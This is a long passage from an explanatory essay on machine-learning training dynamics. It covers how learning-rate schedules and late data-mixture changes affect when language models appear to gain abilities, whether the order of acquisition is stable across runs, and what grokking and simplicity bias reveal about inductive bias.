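In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let the weight norm grow faster late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate more sharply. The final loss was lower than with ordinary weight decay. The benefit therefore doesn't come from small weights themselves, unlike in the simplest theory of grokking.

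Experiments on a larger model support the same conclusion. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, at peak learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012. Higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but lower rates later overtook them. The loss curves for the two lowest rates crossed well after 200 billion tokens.

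Walsh and colleagues then took a checkpoint from each run after 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over 50 billion more. The runs with higher peak rates had higher losses before the decay but improved more during it. The four final losses were almost equal, with that of the lowest-rate run slightly higher. Average scores on nine multiple-choice tests ranged only from 62.5 to 64.1.

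Both studies show this for loss, and Liu and colleagues stress that models with the same loss curve can still differ in their weights, internal representations and abilities. But noise could also hide an ability. Suppose a correct answer needs ten tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the full answer right only 35% of the time. If less noise raises the accuracy per token to 97%, the success rate rises to 74%. If the ability is counted as present only above a 50% success rate, it seems to appear during the decay phase, although the model could almost do the task before.

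To check when an ability developed, researchers can branch off from earlier checkpoints, briefly lower the learning rate on the same data, and test the resulting models. An ability that appears in these branches was probably close to complete long before it appeared in the main run.

### Can a lower rate teach something new?

A lower learning rate can also let a network learn patterns it couldn't learn before. For *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019), Li, Wei and Ma added a small patch to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. A network that started with a small learning rate memorised the patch immediately, while one that started with a large rate didn't learn it until the rate fell.

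The learning rate changed the order in which the networks learned the patterns. Starting with a small rate also made the network rely too much on the patch and do worse on unmodified images. Li, Wei and Ma proved a related result for a two-layer network. They distinguished patterns that generalise easily but are hard to fit, like the patch, from patterns that are easier to fit but harder to generalise. Starting with a small rate made the two-layer network learn the first kind too early and generalise worse on the second.

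Later work suggests that this effect depends on the data. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) used artificial data with simple and complex patterns. On clean data, a small constant rate eventually reached about the same accuracy as a large rate with decay, so the large rate seemed only to speed up training. With 10% noise, the large initial rate gave better accuracy on complex patterns, because it kept the network from memorising the noise.

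*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) links large learning rates to simpler solutions that rely on fewer features. It also summarises other experiments, mostly on artificial tasks, in which networks learned more complex patterns at lower rates. The peak rate barely changed OLMo 2's average scores, but averages could hide a change in which patterns a model learned first.

A jump during the decay phase therefore has two possible explanations, even when the data stay the same. The ability may have been there already, hidden by noise, or the network may have needed smaller updates to learn it. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant phase could help distinguish these explanations. If the noise in the checkpoints is independent, averaging four of them cuts its variance to a quarter without further training. *WSM* uses averaging in place of decay for a similar reason.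 An ability that appears in the averaged model didn't need a lower learning rate. If the ability doesn't appear, the result is less clear, because averaging may not remove enough noise.

### Data-mixture annealing in OLMo 2

In data-mixture annealing, which developers often call mid-training, the data mixture changes as the learning rate falls. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the new mixture typically contains carefully filtered web pages, code, mathematics, question-and-answer data and synthetic textbooks. The length of the phase varies widely. MiniCPM used 20 billion tokens after a trillion tokens of general training, and Nemotron-4 used a trillion after 8 trillion. Some developers also lengthen the context in this phase, which may also contribute to new abilities.

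OLMo 2 is a well-documented case. Its 7-billion-weight version first trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens and then on a very different mixture:

| Source | Main phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95% | 47% |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 21% |
| Instruction data | none | 17% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 7% |
| Academic papers | 2% | 6% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | none | 2% |
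| Code | 2% | almost none |

The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 updates, then followed a cosine schedule that would have reached a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. Walsh and colleagues stopped this schedule at about 4 trillion, when the rate was roughly a fifth of its peak, and lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of the new mixture. They ran this decay three times with the data in different orders and averaged the three models.

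The average score on ten tests rose from 53.0 to 62.9. The largest change was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.1 to 67.5. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, the score rose from 40.7 to 60.8. Other scores changed much less. MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, went from 59.8 to 63.7, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 75.8 to 77.2.

With a threshold of 50%, the ability to solve GSM8K problems emerged in the last 1.3% of training. This timing is weak evidence of how hard such problems are for a language model, because the developers increased the share of mathematics in the training data about 35-fold at that point.

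### Separating the causes

To find out what caused a change like this, researchers can start several runs from the same checkpoint and train them for equally long:

| Data | Learning rate | If the ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Constant | More training was enough |
| Old | Falling | More training with a lower rate was enough |
| New | Constant | More training with new data was enough |
| New | Falling | The full recipe was enough |

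If the ability appears only in the run that combines the new data with the lower learning rate, it needed both. The runs should also have the same context length, and researchers should average checkpoints in either all of them or none.

Walsh and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They lowered the learning rate over 50 billion tokens of either the old mixture or one of several early versions of the new one:

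| Data in the final phase | Multiple-choice tests | Generative tests | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before this phase | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Old mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web text, code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web text and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
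| Better web text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

With the old data, multiple-choice scores still rose nearly three quarters as much as in the best run, but the mathematics score didn't improve. That score comes from only 200 GSM8K problems, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a rise of more than 20 points could not. The learning rate fell in every run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the lower rate from the effect of training on 50 billion more tokens.

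Instruction data raised the mathematics score to 46.0 even without a dedicated source of mathematics. The instructions may have contained worked problems, or they may have taught the model to format its answers as the test requires. In the second case, the model already had some of the ability, but the format of its answers, rather than noise, had hidden it.

Shorter experiments also show how much the form of the data matters. Walsh and colleagues raised the score from 28.5 to 63.5 with only 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics. That data included GSM8K's own training problems and copies of them with different numbers, so the model was trained on almost exactly what the test measures. In another pair of runs, they used a large set of similar problems. The score was 25.0 when the solutions were written as computer code and 65.5 when they were rewritten in ordinary language.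 The learning rate fell to zero in both runs, so a falling rate can't have produced the higher score by itself.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers changed the data without lowering the learning rate further. The rate followed a cosine schedule down to 1% of its peak and stayed there until the main phase ended. The model then trained on new data at a low constant rate. A sudden drop in the rate therefore could not have caused an ability that first appeared after the switch, but extra training or longer contexts could have.

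The effect of changing the data late in training can depend on the learning rate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with curated data gave the best average score, 38.1. Under the cosine schedule, curated data lowered the score slightly. The developers suspect that the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt. Both schedules lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the cosine schedule was almost at its minimum when the curated data arrived. If the WSD decay was linear, its average rate over this data was about five times the cosine schedule's.

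### When the best data arrive too late

The same conflict affects any curriculum that saves its best data for last, unlike the vocabulary-based orders that Elgaar and Amiri tested. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted training data from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted data clearly beat shuffled data. Under the usual decay, most of this advantage disappeared because the best examples arrived when updates were very small.

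They found two remedies: lowering the learning rate less, and keeping it constant while averaging the last checkpoints. In 1.5-billion-weight models trained on 30 billion tokens, a combined approach improved the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the second remedy. Its developers let the rate decay, then resumed training from a late checkpoint at a constant rate and averaged six later checkpoints.

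*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that changing only the learning-rate schedule can reverse where new data is best placed. The researchers took a 630-million-weight model that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 10% of these tokens were mathematics, placed either all at the end or earlier and mixed with web text. Mixing them in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but putting them all at the end was better when the rate was constant.

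If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, it averages 5% of the peak over the last 10% of updates and 10% of the peak over the last 20%. Spreading the mathematics over the last 20%, mixed half and half with web text, therefore gives each mathematical example about twice as much effect as concentrating it in the last 10%. But starting earlier also leaves more time for web text to weaken what the model has learned from the mathematics. At a constant rate, an earlier start has this drawback without the benefit of larger updates.

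Keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics data was added, and lowering it only later, gave a lower loss than either a constant rate or a decay that started with the new data. In all 19 sets of runs, the best decay covered between 10% and 40% of the period after the data was added.

Developers can also measure a finished model's loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order, to see which part of training it retained best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) does this and proposes placing the best data where the loss is lowest. When the learning rate drops in steps, that point can come well before the end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that even with a straight-line decay to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the final phase. If a model fails to gain an ability after a late change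 of data, the new data may therefore have come too late in the schedule, and the model might have learned the ability from the same examples a little earlier.

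## Does the order of acquisition survive when the timing moves?

Batch size, data order, weight decay and the learning rate can all make an ability appear thousands of updates earlier or later. If abilities still appear in the same order, we might learn something about them from that order even when we can't from the exact times. If the order changes too, as in sequence heterochrony, it is no more reliable than the times.

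Separately trained language models acquire many skills in a similar order. The order is most consistent for broad stages of training, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary training runs on similar text.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with simple skills before the skills built from them. They used ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families.

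Their 91 tasks include 53 simple ones, such as copying a string, capitalising a letter, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain simple steps. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", and in another it must translate "hola" into English and reverse the result to get "olleh". A task's emergence time was the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeded 80%.

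Copying came early in all the models, as did working out whom a pronoun refers to in a simple sentence. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder reasoning and many composite tasks came last, if at all.

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of models. The average over the 45 pairs was .81. The correlations ranged from .64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 model, to .93, among the larger OLMo models. The correlation between Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of the same size, was .87, even though Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on much more code.

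### What a rank correlation keeps and discards

A rank correlation depends only on the order of events. If d is the difference between a task's ranks in two runs and n is the number of tasks, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are invented emergence times, in updates, for five tasks in four runs:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
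| Capitals | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Plurals | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Translation | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Arithmetic | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| ρ with run 1 | – | 1 | .9 | 0 |

In run 2 every task takes twice as long, but the ranks stay the same, so the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if arithmetic took a million updates. Swapping the first two tasks, as in run 3, lowers the correlation only to .9. In run 4 arithmetic moves from last place to first, and the correlation drops to 0 even though the other four tasks keep their order.

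The correlation therefore doesn't show the times, the gaps between them, or which tasks moved. An average of .81 is also consistent with a lot of reordering. If there are no ties and the variation is roughly bell-shaped, about one pair of tasks in five appears in opposite orders in two models, compared with one in two if the orders were unrelated.

### The choice of threshold

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine of the models with other definitions of emergence:

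| Emergence defined as reaching | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| 50% of the model's best score on the task | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | .50 | .08 | .77 |

The agreement drops sharply when the threshold is relative. The correlation between the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 model is .66 when the threshold is 80% accuracy but .08 when it is 80% of the best score.

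Liu and colleagues suggest that an absolute threshold marks when a model can really do a task, while a weak model may reach most of its low best score early. This is a reasonable objection to relative thresholds, since a model that peaks at 5% accuracy reaches 80% of its best score at 4%, which may be luck.

But absolute thresholds can make the agreement look too strong. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model hadn't learned by the end of training in a shared last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks seem to learn in a similar order. If two models learn the same five of ten tasks in exactly opposite orders and fail at the other five, the rank correlation over all ten is still .72 (tied tasks share their average rank).

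Some of the real tasks were in this position. Composites that end with reversing a word, such as "hola" to "olleh", usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training. Part of the .81 correlation must therefore come from both models failing the same tasks. Calculating the correlation only for tasks that both models learn would remove this effect.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to show whether the earliest abilities emerge in a stable order. Liu and colleagues describe them as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but induction heads formed within the first 5 billion tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues. Anything that happened in that period would appear at the same checkpoint. Later abilities that emerge a few billion tokens apart will often tie as well. A few of the tasks have only five or ten questions, which adds noise.

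### Broad phases of training

The order of broader stages looks more stable. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen compared the probabilities models gave to words against three simple predictors: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of its context.

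They found three phases. In the first, the models' predictions increasingly follow how common each word is. In the second, the influence of word frequency weakens while that of five-word sequences grows. In the third, both influences level off. Meaning also starts to influence predictions early and continues to do so.

All the models went through these phases in the same order. They included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and models with two other architectures (Mamba and RWKV), and between them they were trained on two collections of text. In one set of runs, from update 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at .93 or more, even across architectures.

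The timing of the phases varied across models. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Models trained with about half a million tokens per update generally reached the phases in fewer updates than Pythia models trained with about 2 million. The phases therefore don't begin at the same number of updates or tokens in every model.

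Changing only the seed gives a similar result. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. The paper then used statistics of the weights to sort the checkpoints into five states, as Elgaar and Amiri later did to compare data orders.

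In 48 of the 50 runs, the networks moved through the states in a single sequence. The two exceptions, both with 410 million weights, fell back to an earlier state, with a spike in loss and a sudden drop in test scores. Changing the seed can therefore occasionally disturb even the broad course of training.

Runs with different seeds were less consistent on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about .7 around update 1,000, then fell to about .5 by update 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of .5 means that two runs give the same answer about 63% of the time. Two runs can reach the same stage with similar overall scores but answer different questions correctly.

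### The same ability in different seeds

Baherwani and colleagues looked at individual abilities in what appear to be the same 50 runs and found much less regularity. They found wide scatter and occasional failures for continuing a numbered list and for identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people, as they had for copying a string. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average and more reliably.

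The scatter in emergence times seems to come from how long a network takes to form the right attention patterns. For each ability, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability into the last checkpoint without it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The rest of the network was nearly ready, so the emergence time depended largely on when those patterns formed.

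Random times don't always change the order. Suppose the emergence times of two abilities vary independently between seeds, each following a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that their averages are a distance D apart. The ability that usually comes second then comes first with probability

Φ(−D / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D equals s, the order reverses in 24% of runs. If D is three times s, it reverses in only 2%. Completing a word that appeared earlier in the text usually emerges early, even in small models, while identifying the recipient is often still missing in models with around 124 million weights. These two should rarely swap places, but abilities with similar average times could swap often.

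This helps to reconcile the results with those of Liu and colleagues, whose tasks range from copying to multi-step arithmetic. The two studies also measured abilities differently. Baherwani and colleagues timed each ability on a single prompt, and they report that a model can succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times. Liu and colleagues averaged over many prompts for most of their tasks, which removes some of this variation.

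An ability that never appears has no place in the order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests why this happens mainly in small models: they lack the capacity for every ability, so abilities compete, and the starting weights and data order influence which ones the model acquires. To imitate many separate runs with less compute, the researchers gave two pretrained models new random upper layers and continued training them, with 80 restarts for each mixture of data.

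The clearest case of a random order comes from an artificial task. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to turn 16 random bits into 16 new ones. Each new bit was the parity of three particular input bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them were 1. The network learned the 16 rules abruptly, often one at a time, and the order varied between random seeds. Every rule used the same number of bits and came up in every example, so difficulty and frequency did little to favor any particular order.

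### Forced and contingent order

The order in which a network acquires two abilities is forced if one ability needs the other as a part. For example, a network that produces "RUNNING" by forming "running" and then capitalising it must be able to do both steps. The order is contingent if neither ability needs the other and one comes first for some other reason, such as being more common in the data.

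Arithmetic explains part of a forced order. If a model gets two steps of a task right independently, with probabilities p and q, it gets the whole task right with probability p · q, which can't exceed either one. For example, steps with 85% and 90% accuracy give only 76.5% on the whole task. When emergence means reaching 80% accuracy, a composite task that works this way can't emerge before its parts.

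Liu and colleagues did not find this order consistently. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. The 54 may include cases where the composite and a component appeared at the same checkpoint, or where the model never learned the composite.

A model can learn a composite task before its components if it doesn't solve the composite by chaining them. Liu and colleagues cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that language models solve some composite tasks step by step and others directly. The tests for composites and components may also not be comparable. All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved giving a first letter. The example of the simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence, while the composites start from a single word, which may be easier.

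In another experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training, using the learning curves of tasks that produced similar internal states in the same model. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by about 13 percentage points of accuracy. Composite tasks seem to share something that their components lack, perhaps the basic ability to chain steps.

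Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task in which the dependence is much clearer. The input has 64 bits, and each of four simple subtasks is to compute the parity of a different set of four bits. The composite subtask is to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits, which a network can do by combining the four simple answers. When all five subtasks were equally common, the networks learned the simple ones first, so frequency can't explain the order.

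When the training data included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples. When Michaud and colleagues removed the subtasks, none of 40 did. In principle a network could find all 16 bits at once, but this is so hard that in practice it has to learn the subtasks first. The subtasks may also help in ways other than providing answers to reuse, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer still learned the composite when the subtasks were present, even though they have no later hidden layer in which to combine those answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real skills depend on one another this strongly.

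Frequency matters more when subtasks are independent. Michaud and colleagues describe an earlier version of the task, without composites, in which when a network learned each subtask depended on how common it was. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that rarer skills tend to come later, and proposes giving more weight to examples with a high loss to compensate. However, this would also give more weight to random noise, which has a high loss but contains nothing to learn.

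Much of the order that Liu and colleagues found could be contingent in this sense. Knowing a country's currency doesn't require knowing how to form a plural, but web text contains far more plurals than currencies. Models trained on similar text could therefore learn skills and facts in the same order simply because the text has similar frequencies.

The phases in word prediction are harder to classify. Michaelov and colleagues think the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive influence on them. Knowing how common a word is isn't strictly necessary for learning which word completes a five-word sequence. But no choice of text can make a sequence more common than the words in it, so this order may come from frequency and still be very hard to reverse.

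### Changing the order on purpose

The four main studies of language models here, by Liu, Michaelov, van der Wal, Baherwani and their colleagues, all examined ordinary training runs. Their models differ in size, architecture, seed and data, but nobody chose those differences to make a late language skill appear before an early one. Agreement between such runs is evidence that the order is typical of ordinary training, but much weaker evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to change it.

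Elgaar and Amiri sorted an entire corpus and found that the broad phases of training kept their order. But their comparison left out the run in which they reversed one of the curricula, and it covered only three ways of sorting text, none of which targeted the order of particular skills.

Researchers have deliberately changed the order of acquisition in image models. Li, Wei and Ma did so in their experiment with patched photographs by changing only the learning rate. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) changed the data instead in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained a model to generate pictures of large red, large blue and small red objects, then asked it for small blue ones, which it had never seen. To succeed, the model had to learn colour and size as separate properties.

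Park and colleagues varied the contrast between the two colours and the difference between the two sizes. The more a property changed the picture, the faster the model learned it, so it learned colour first when the colour contrast was strong and size first when the size difference was large. They confirmed the general pattern with photographs of faces. Neither colour nor size is part of the other, so changing the pictures was enough to reverse the order.

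## Does early appearance show that training favours a behaviour?

If one behaviour appears before another in every run that anyone has tried, there is a good argument that training favours the first one. Gradient descent uses only local information, so the behaviour that appears first is the one that was easiest to reach from a random start. The researcher chose only the network, the task and the data. If networks nearly always solve the task in one particular way first, that probably reflects a tendency of the training process, called an inductive bias.

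The Bau Lab, a research group that studies how neural networks work internally, applies this reasoning to induction heads in its course material. The lab takes their sudden emergence as a sign that induction is a "natural" circuit, which gradient descent finds reliably.

Whether this follows depends on what "natural" or "favours" means. There are at least three possibilities:

- Training favours a behaviour in speed if networks learn it sooner than a rival behaviour under a given training recipe.
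- Training favours a behaviour in outcome if networks settle on it and keep it when training runs long enough.
- Networks reach a behaviour reliably if they acquire it under nearly all ordinary seeds, data orders and schedules.

Early appearance is direct evidence only of how quickly a behaviour is learned. Any conclusion about outcome or reliability requires a further reason to think that they correlate with speed.

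### Simple patterns first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the research on this simplicity bias. Image classifiers first learn differences between the average images of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and later more complex statistics. Networks also tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. In OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, early checkpoints predict roughly flattened versions of the final shapes, as if the network learned one spatial dimension after another.

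The simplest case shows where such an order can come from. Suppose a linear model has to learn several independent parts of an answer, and that part i appears in the training data with strength s_i. Under gradient descent, the share of part i still missing after t updates is

error_i(t) = (1 − η · s_i)^t

With η = 0.1, a part with strength 1 takes about 28 updates to come within 5% of its correct value, and a part with strength 0.01 takes about 3,000. The model always learns the stronger part first but ends up learning both, so training favours the stronger part only in speed.

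When two features can do the same job, how fast each is learned can decide how much the trained network relies on it. Suppose two features each predict the answer perfectly, but one is three times as large as the other. If both weights start at zero, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so the larger feature's weight grows three times as fast and its contribution to the answer grows nine times as fast. By the time the error reaches zero, the larger feature supplies nine tenths of the answer, and it keeps that share because no error remains to strengthen the other feature.

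An early lead therefore lasts if the first solution removes the error that its rival needs in order to develop, and if nothing else keeps changing the weights. These conditions often fail in real training. While training networks on real data, Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested them on artificial data that kept only the simpler statistics of the real data. The loss on the artificial data fell at first, then rose because the networks came to rely on patterns that this data lacked.

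Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes how language models also move past their early phases, in which their predictions follow word frequencies and then longer and longer word sequences. The evidence for simplicity bias is therefore largely about strategies that networks use only temporarily. For example, predicting a flat protein is a stage on the way to predicting a three-dimensional one, not the solution that training favours.

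Biderman and colleagues also raise the possibility that the bias is towards whatever is most frequent in the training data, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. In that case, the order of learning would reflect the data more than any bias in gradient descent towards simplicity.

### The solution that training leaves

Grokking is the clearest case in which the solution a network learns first differs from the one it ends with. When Truong and colleagues trained ten networks on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1.0, all ten had fitted the training pairs by step 1,200, and they grokked between steps 1,600 and 2,200. Memorisation comes first in grokking by definition, but the networks then leave it for another solution. Truong and colleagues continued five runs for 5,000 steps after grokking, and none showed any tendency to return to memorisation.

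A single checkpoint can be even more misleading than the order. In these experiments, all twenty networks trained with a weight decay of 0.3 or 0.1 eventually generalised. But a researcher who saved only step 5,000 would find generalisation in the average run with 0.3 and none with 0.1, and might conclude that weaker weight decay favours memorisation.

There is some evidence that the general solution was also present early, before it showed in the networks' behaviour. Truong and colleagues measured how much of a network's output signal lay outside the 21 frequencies that grokked networks mainly use. A lookup table with random answers for the unseen pairs would have at least 78% of its signal outside them. Shortly before grokking, the networks had only about 12%, even though they still failed on the unseen pairs. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found when they measured the circular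 method directly. But early appearance still doesn't show that training favours a solution, because which solution came first depends on whether we measure behaviour or internal structure.

What training favours in outcome also depends on the recipe. Pracher and colleagues sorted the 7,560 runs in their grid of learning rates and weight decays by how they ended. The task was addition modulo 23, and a network passed if its accuracy was above 90%. They give one example of each ending:

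| State at the end of the run | η | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on training pairs only | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
| Correct on training and unseen pairs | 2.4 | 0.00012 |
| Was correct on training pairs, then lost them | 1.4 | 0.0012 |
| Never correct on training pairs | 29 | 0.00019 |

In the third row, weight decay was strong enough to undo even the memorised answers. The run in the first row may just be unfinished. The network in the second row has an ηλ about ten times as large as the first, and it reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 8,300. If the weight-decay clock holds, the network in the first row would need around 80,000 updates to reach the same accuracy.

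The optimizer also matters. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate and weight decay, the weights shrank almost to zero and no network even memorised the training pairs. A claim that training favours one of the two solutions therefore means little unless it specifies the training setup.

In grokking, a general method replaces memorised answers, so an early observer would underestimate how well the final network generalises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises experiments in which the reverse happened. Transformers trained on artificial tasks first learned to work out answers from examples in their context, then switched to answers stored in their weights while the training loss was still falling. How long the first ability lasted depended partly on regularisation, such as weight decay. An early observer of these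 experiments would have overestimated how well the final network learns from context.

Even some induction heads may be a stage in the development of other heads. The same survey cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads in language models turn into heads that represent the whole task shown in the prompt. These later heads come to matter most when a model learns from a few examples.

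### Does a sudden onset suggest reliability?

The Bau Lab infers from a circuit's sudden onset that networks find it reliably. An abrupt rise often means that a mechanism has several parts that are of little use without one another, as in the equations of Zucchet and colleagues. It doesn't show how many seeds or recipes lead to that mechanism. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, networks learned parity rules abruptly but in a different order from seed to seed, and some small language models never learned to copy a string.

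The case for induction heads is stronger, but it rests on the many different models in which they have formed. The Bau Lab itself lists similar timing across random seeds as something to check when identifying a sudden transition, and that is the check relevant to reliability. However, no induction heads formed when Aoyama and colleagues trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

Agreement between seeds early in training does not reliably predict later agreement either. Trott describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025), who compared the predictions of language models trained with different random seeds. The predictions converged sharply at first and then drifted apart. They later converged again slowly, mainly in the larger models. Trott suspects that the first convergence comes from simple word statistics that even small models can learn. If he is right, the early agreement reflects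 a way of predicting text that all the models later move beyond.

### The case for studying history

A network's history still matters. Saphra has argued for years that researchers can't understand a trained model without it. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she compares researchers who study only the finished network with Europeans who once believed that a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in her nest, because it gave her a chance to show Christian hospitality. Without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, it was hard to see that the cuckoo was tricking the host.

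Saphra lists several ways a network's past could explain its present structure. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been necessary for something that developed later, as sensing light had to come before a complex eye. It may have competed with another feature, or it may be a side effect of training.

Selective neurons in image classifiers seem to be vestigial, although they look essential because each responds strongly to images of one class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that traces them to early training, and the neurons are still there at the end. To show that training favours a structure in outcome, researchers therefore need to show that the network's performance depends on the structure, as well as that it is present in the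 final checkpoint.

Saphra similarly writes that a feature's presence at the end of training is by itself weak evidence about inductive bias. She cites Lovering and colleagues, who learned more about a fine-tuned model from how accessible a feature was at the start of fine-tuning, combined with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, than from a test at the end. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.) Early evidence can therefore help predict an outcome, but in this case it was used alongside knowledge of the data.

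Slower training can be mistaken for a lasting difference, as an example from Saphra's own research shows. She and her colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The runs might have reached different solutions, or they might all have been heading for the same one at different speeds. The team couldn't tell which from the final models, so they looked at intermediate checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, which suggests that they were trapped, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

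Early events in training can also determine the outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which poor data caused permanent deficits if it came early in training, but not if it came later. Frankle and colleagues (2020) restarted training from saved checkpoints with different random noise. Restarts from early checkpoints could end in separate low-loss regions, while restarts from later ones tended to end in the same region. What a network has learned by a certain point can therefore limit where it ends up. This is the best reason to think that how quickly a network learns something sometimes affects the outcome.

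Biderman and colleagues want the field to move from describing finished models to predicting, redirecting and eventually designing their training. For this to work, early training must influence the final model, but networks needn't keep whatever they learn first. Saphra, too, insists that causal claims need interventions, and that watching a training run isn't always enough.

### What a movable time refutes

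The ease with which researchers can shift emergence times looks like a decisive objection to reading anything into them. It does refute broad claims, but it leaves narrow ones standing. Let T_A(r) and T_B(r) be the emergence times of behaviours A and B under recipe r. That recipe favours A in speed if

T_A(r) < T_B(r)

A careful measurement with several seeds can establish that behaviour A appears before behaviour B under one training recipe, and that finding stays true even if another recipe gives a different result. The claim that training in general produces A sooner is much stronger. It requires A to appear first under nearly all ordinary recipes, which repeated runs of a single recipe can't establish.

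Whether the order of two behaviours reverses matters more than how much their timing shifts. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) confirms that the delay before grokking is almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, so it can become very long or very short, but memorisation still comes first. In Park and colleagues' experiments with generated pictures, the order in which models learned colour and size reversed when the pictures changed. The claim that image models learn colour before size is therefore true of some datasets and false of others, even if the timing of either shifted much less than the timing of grokking does.

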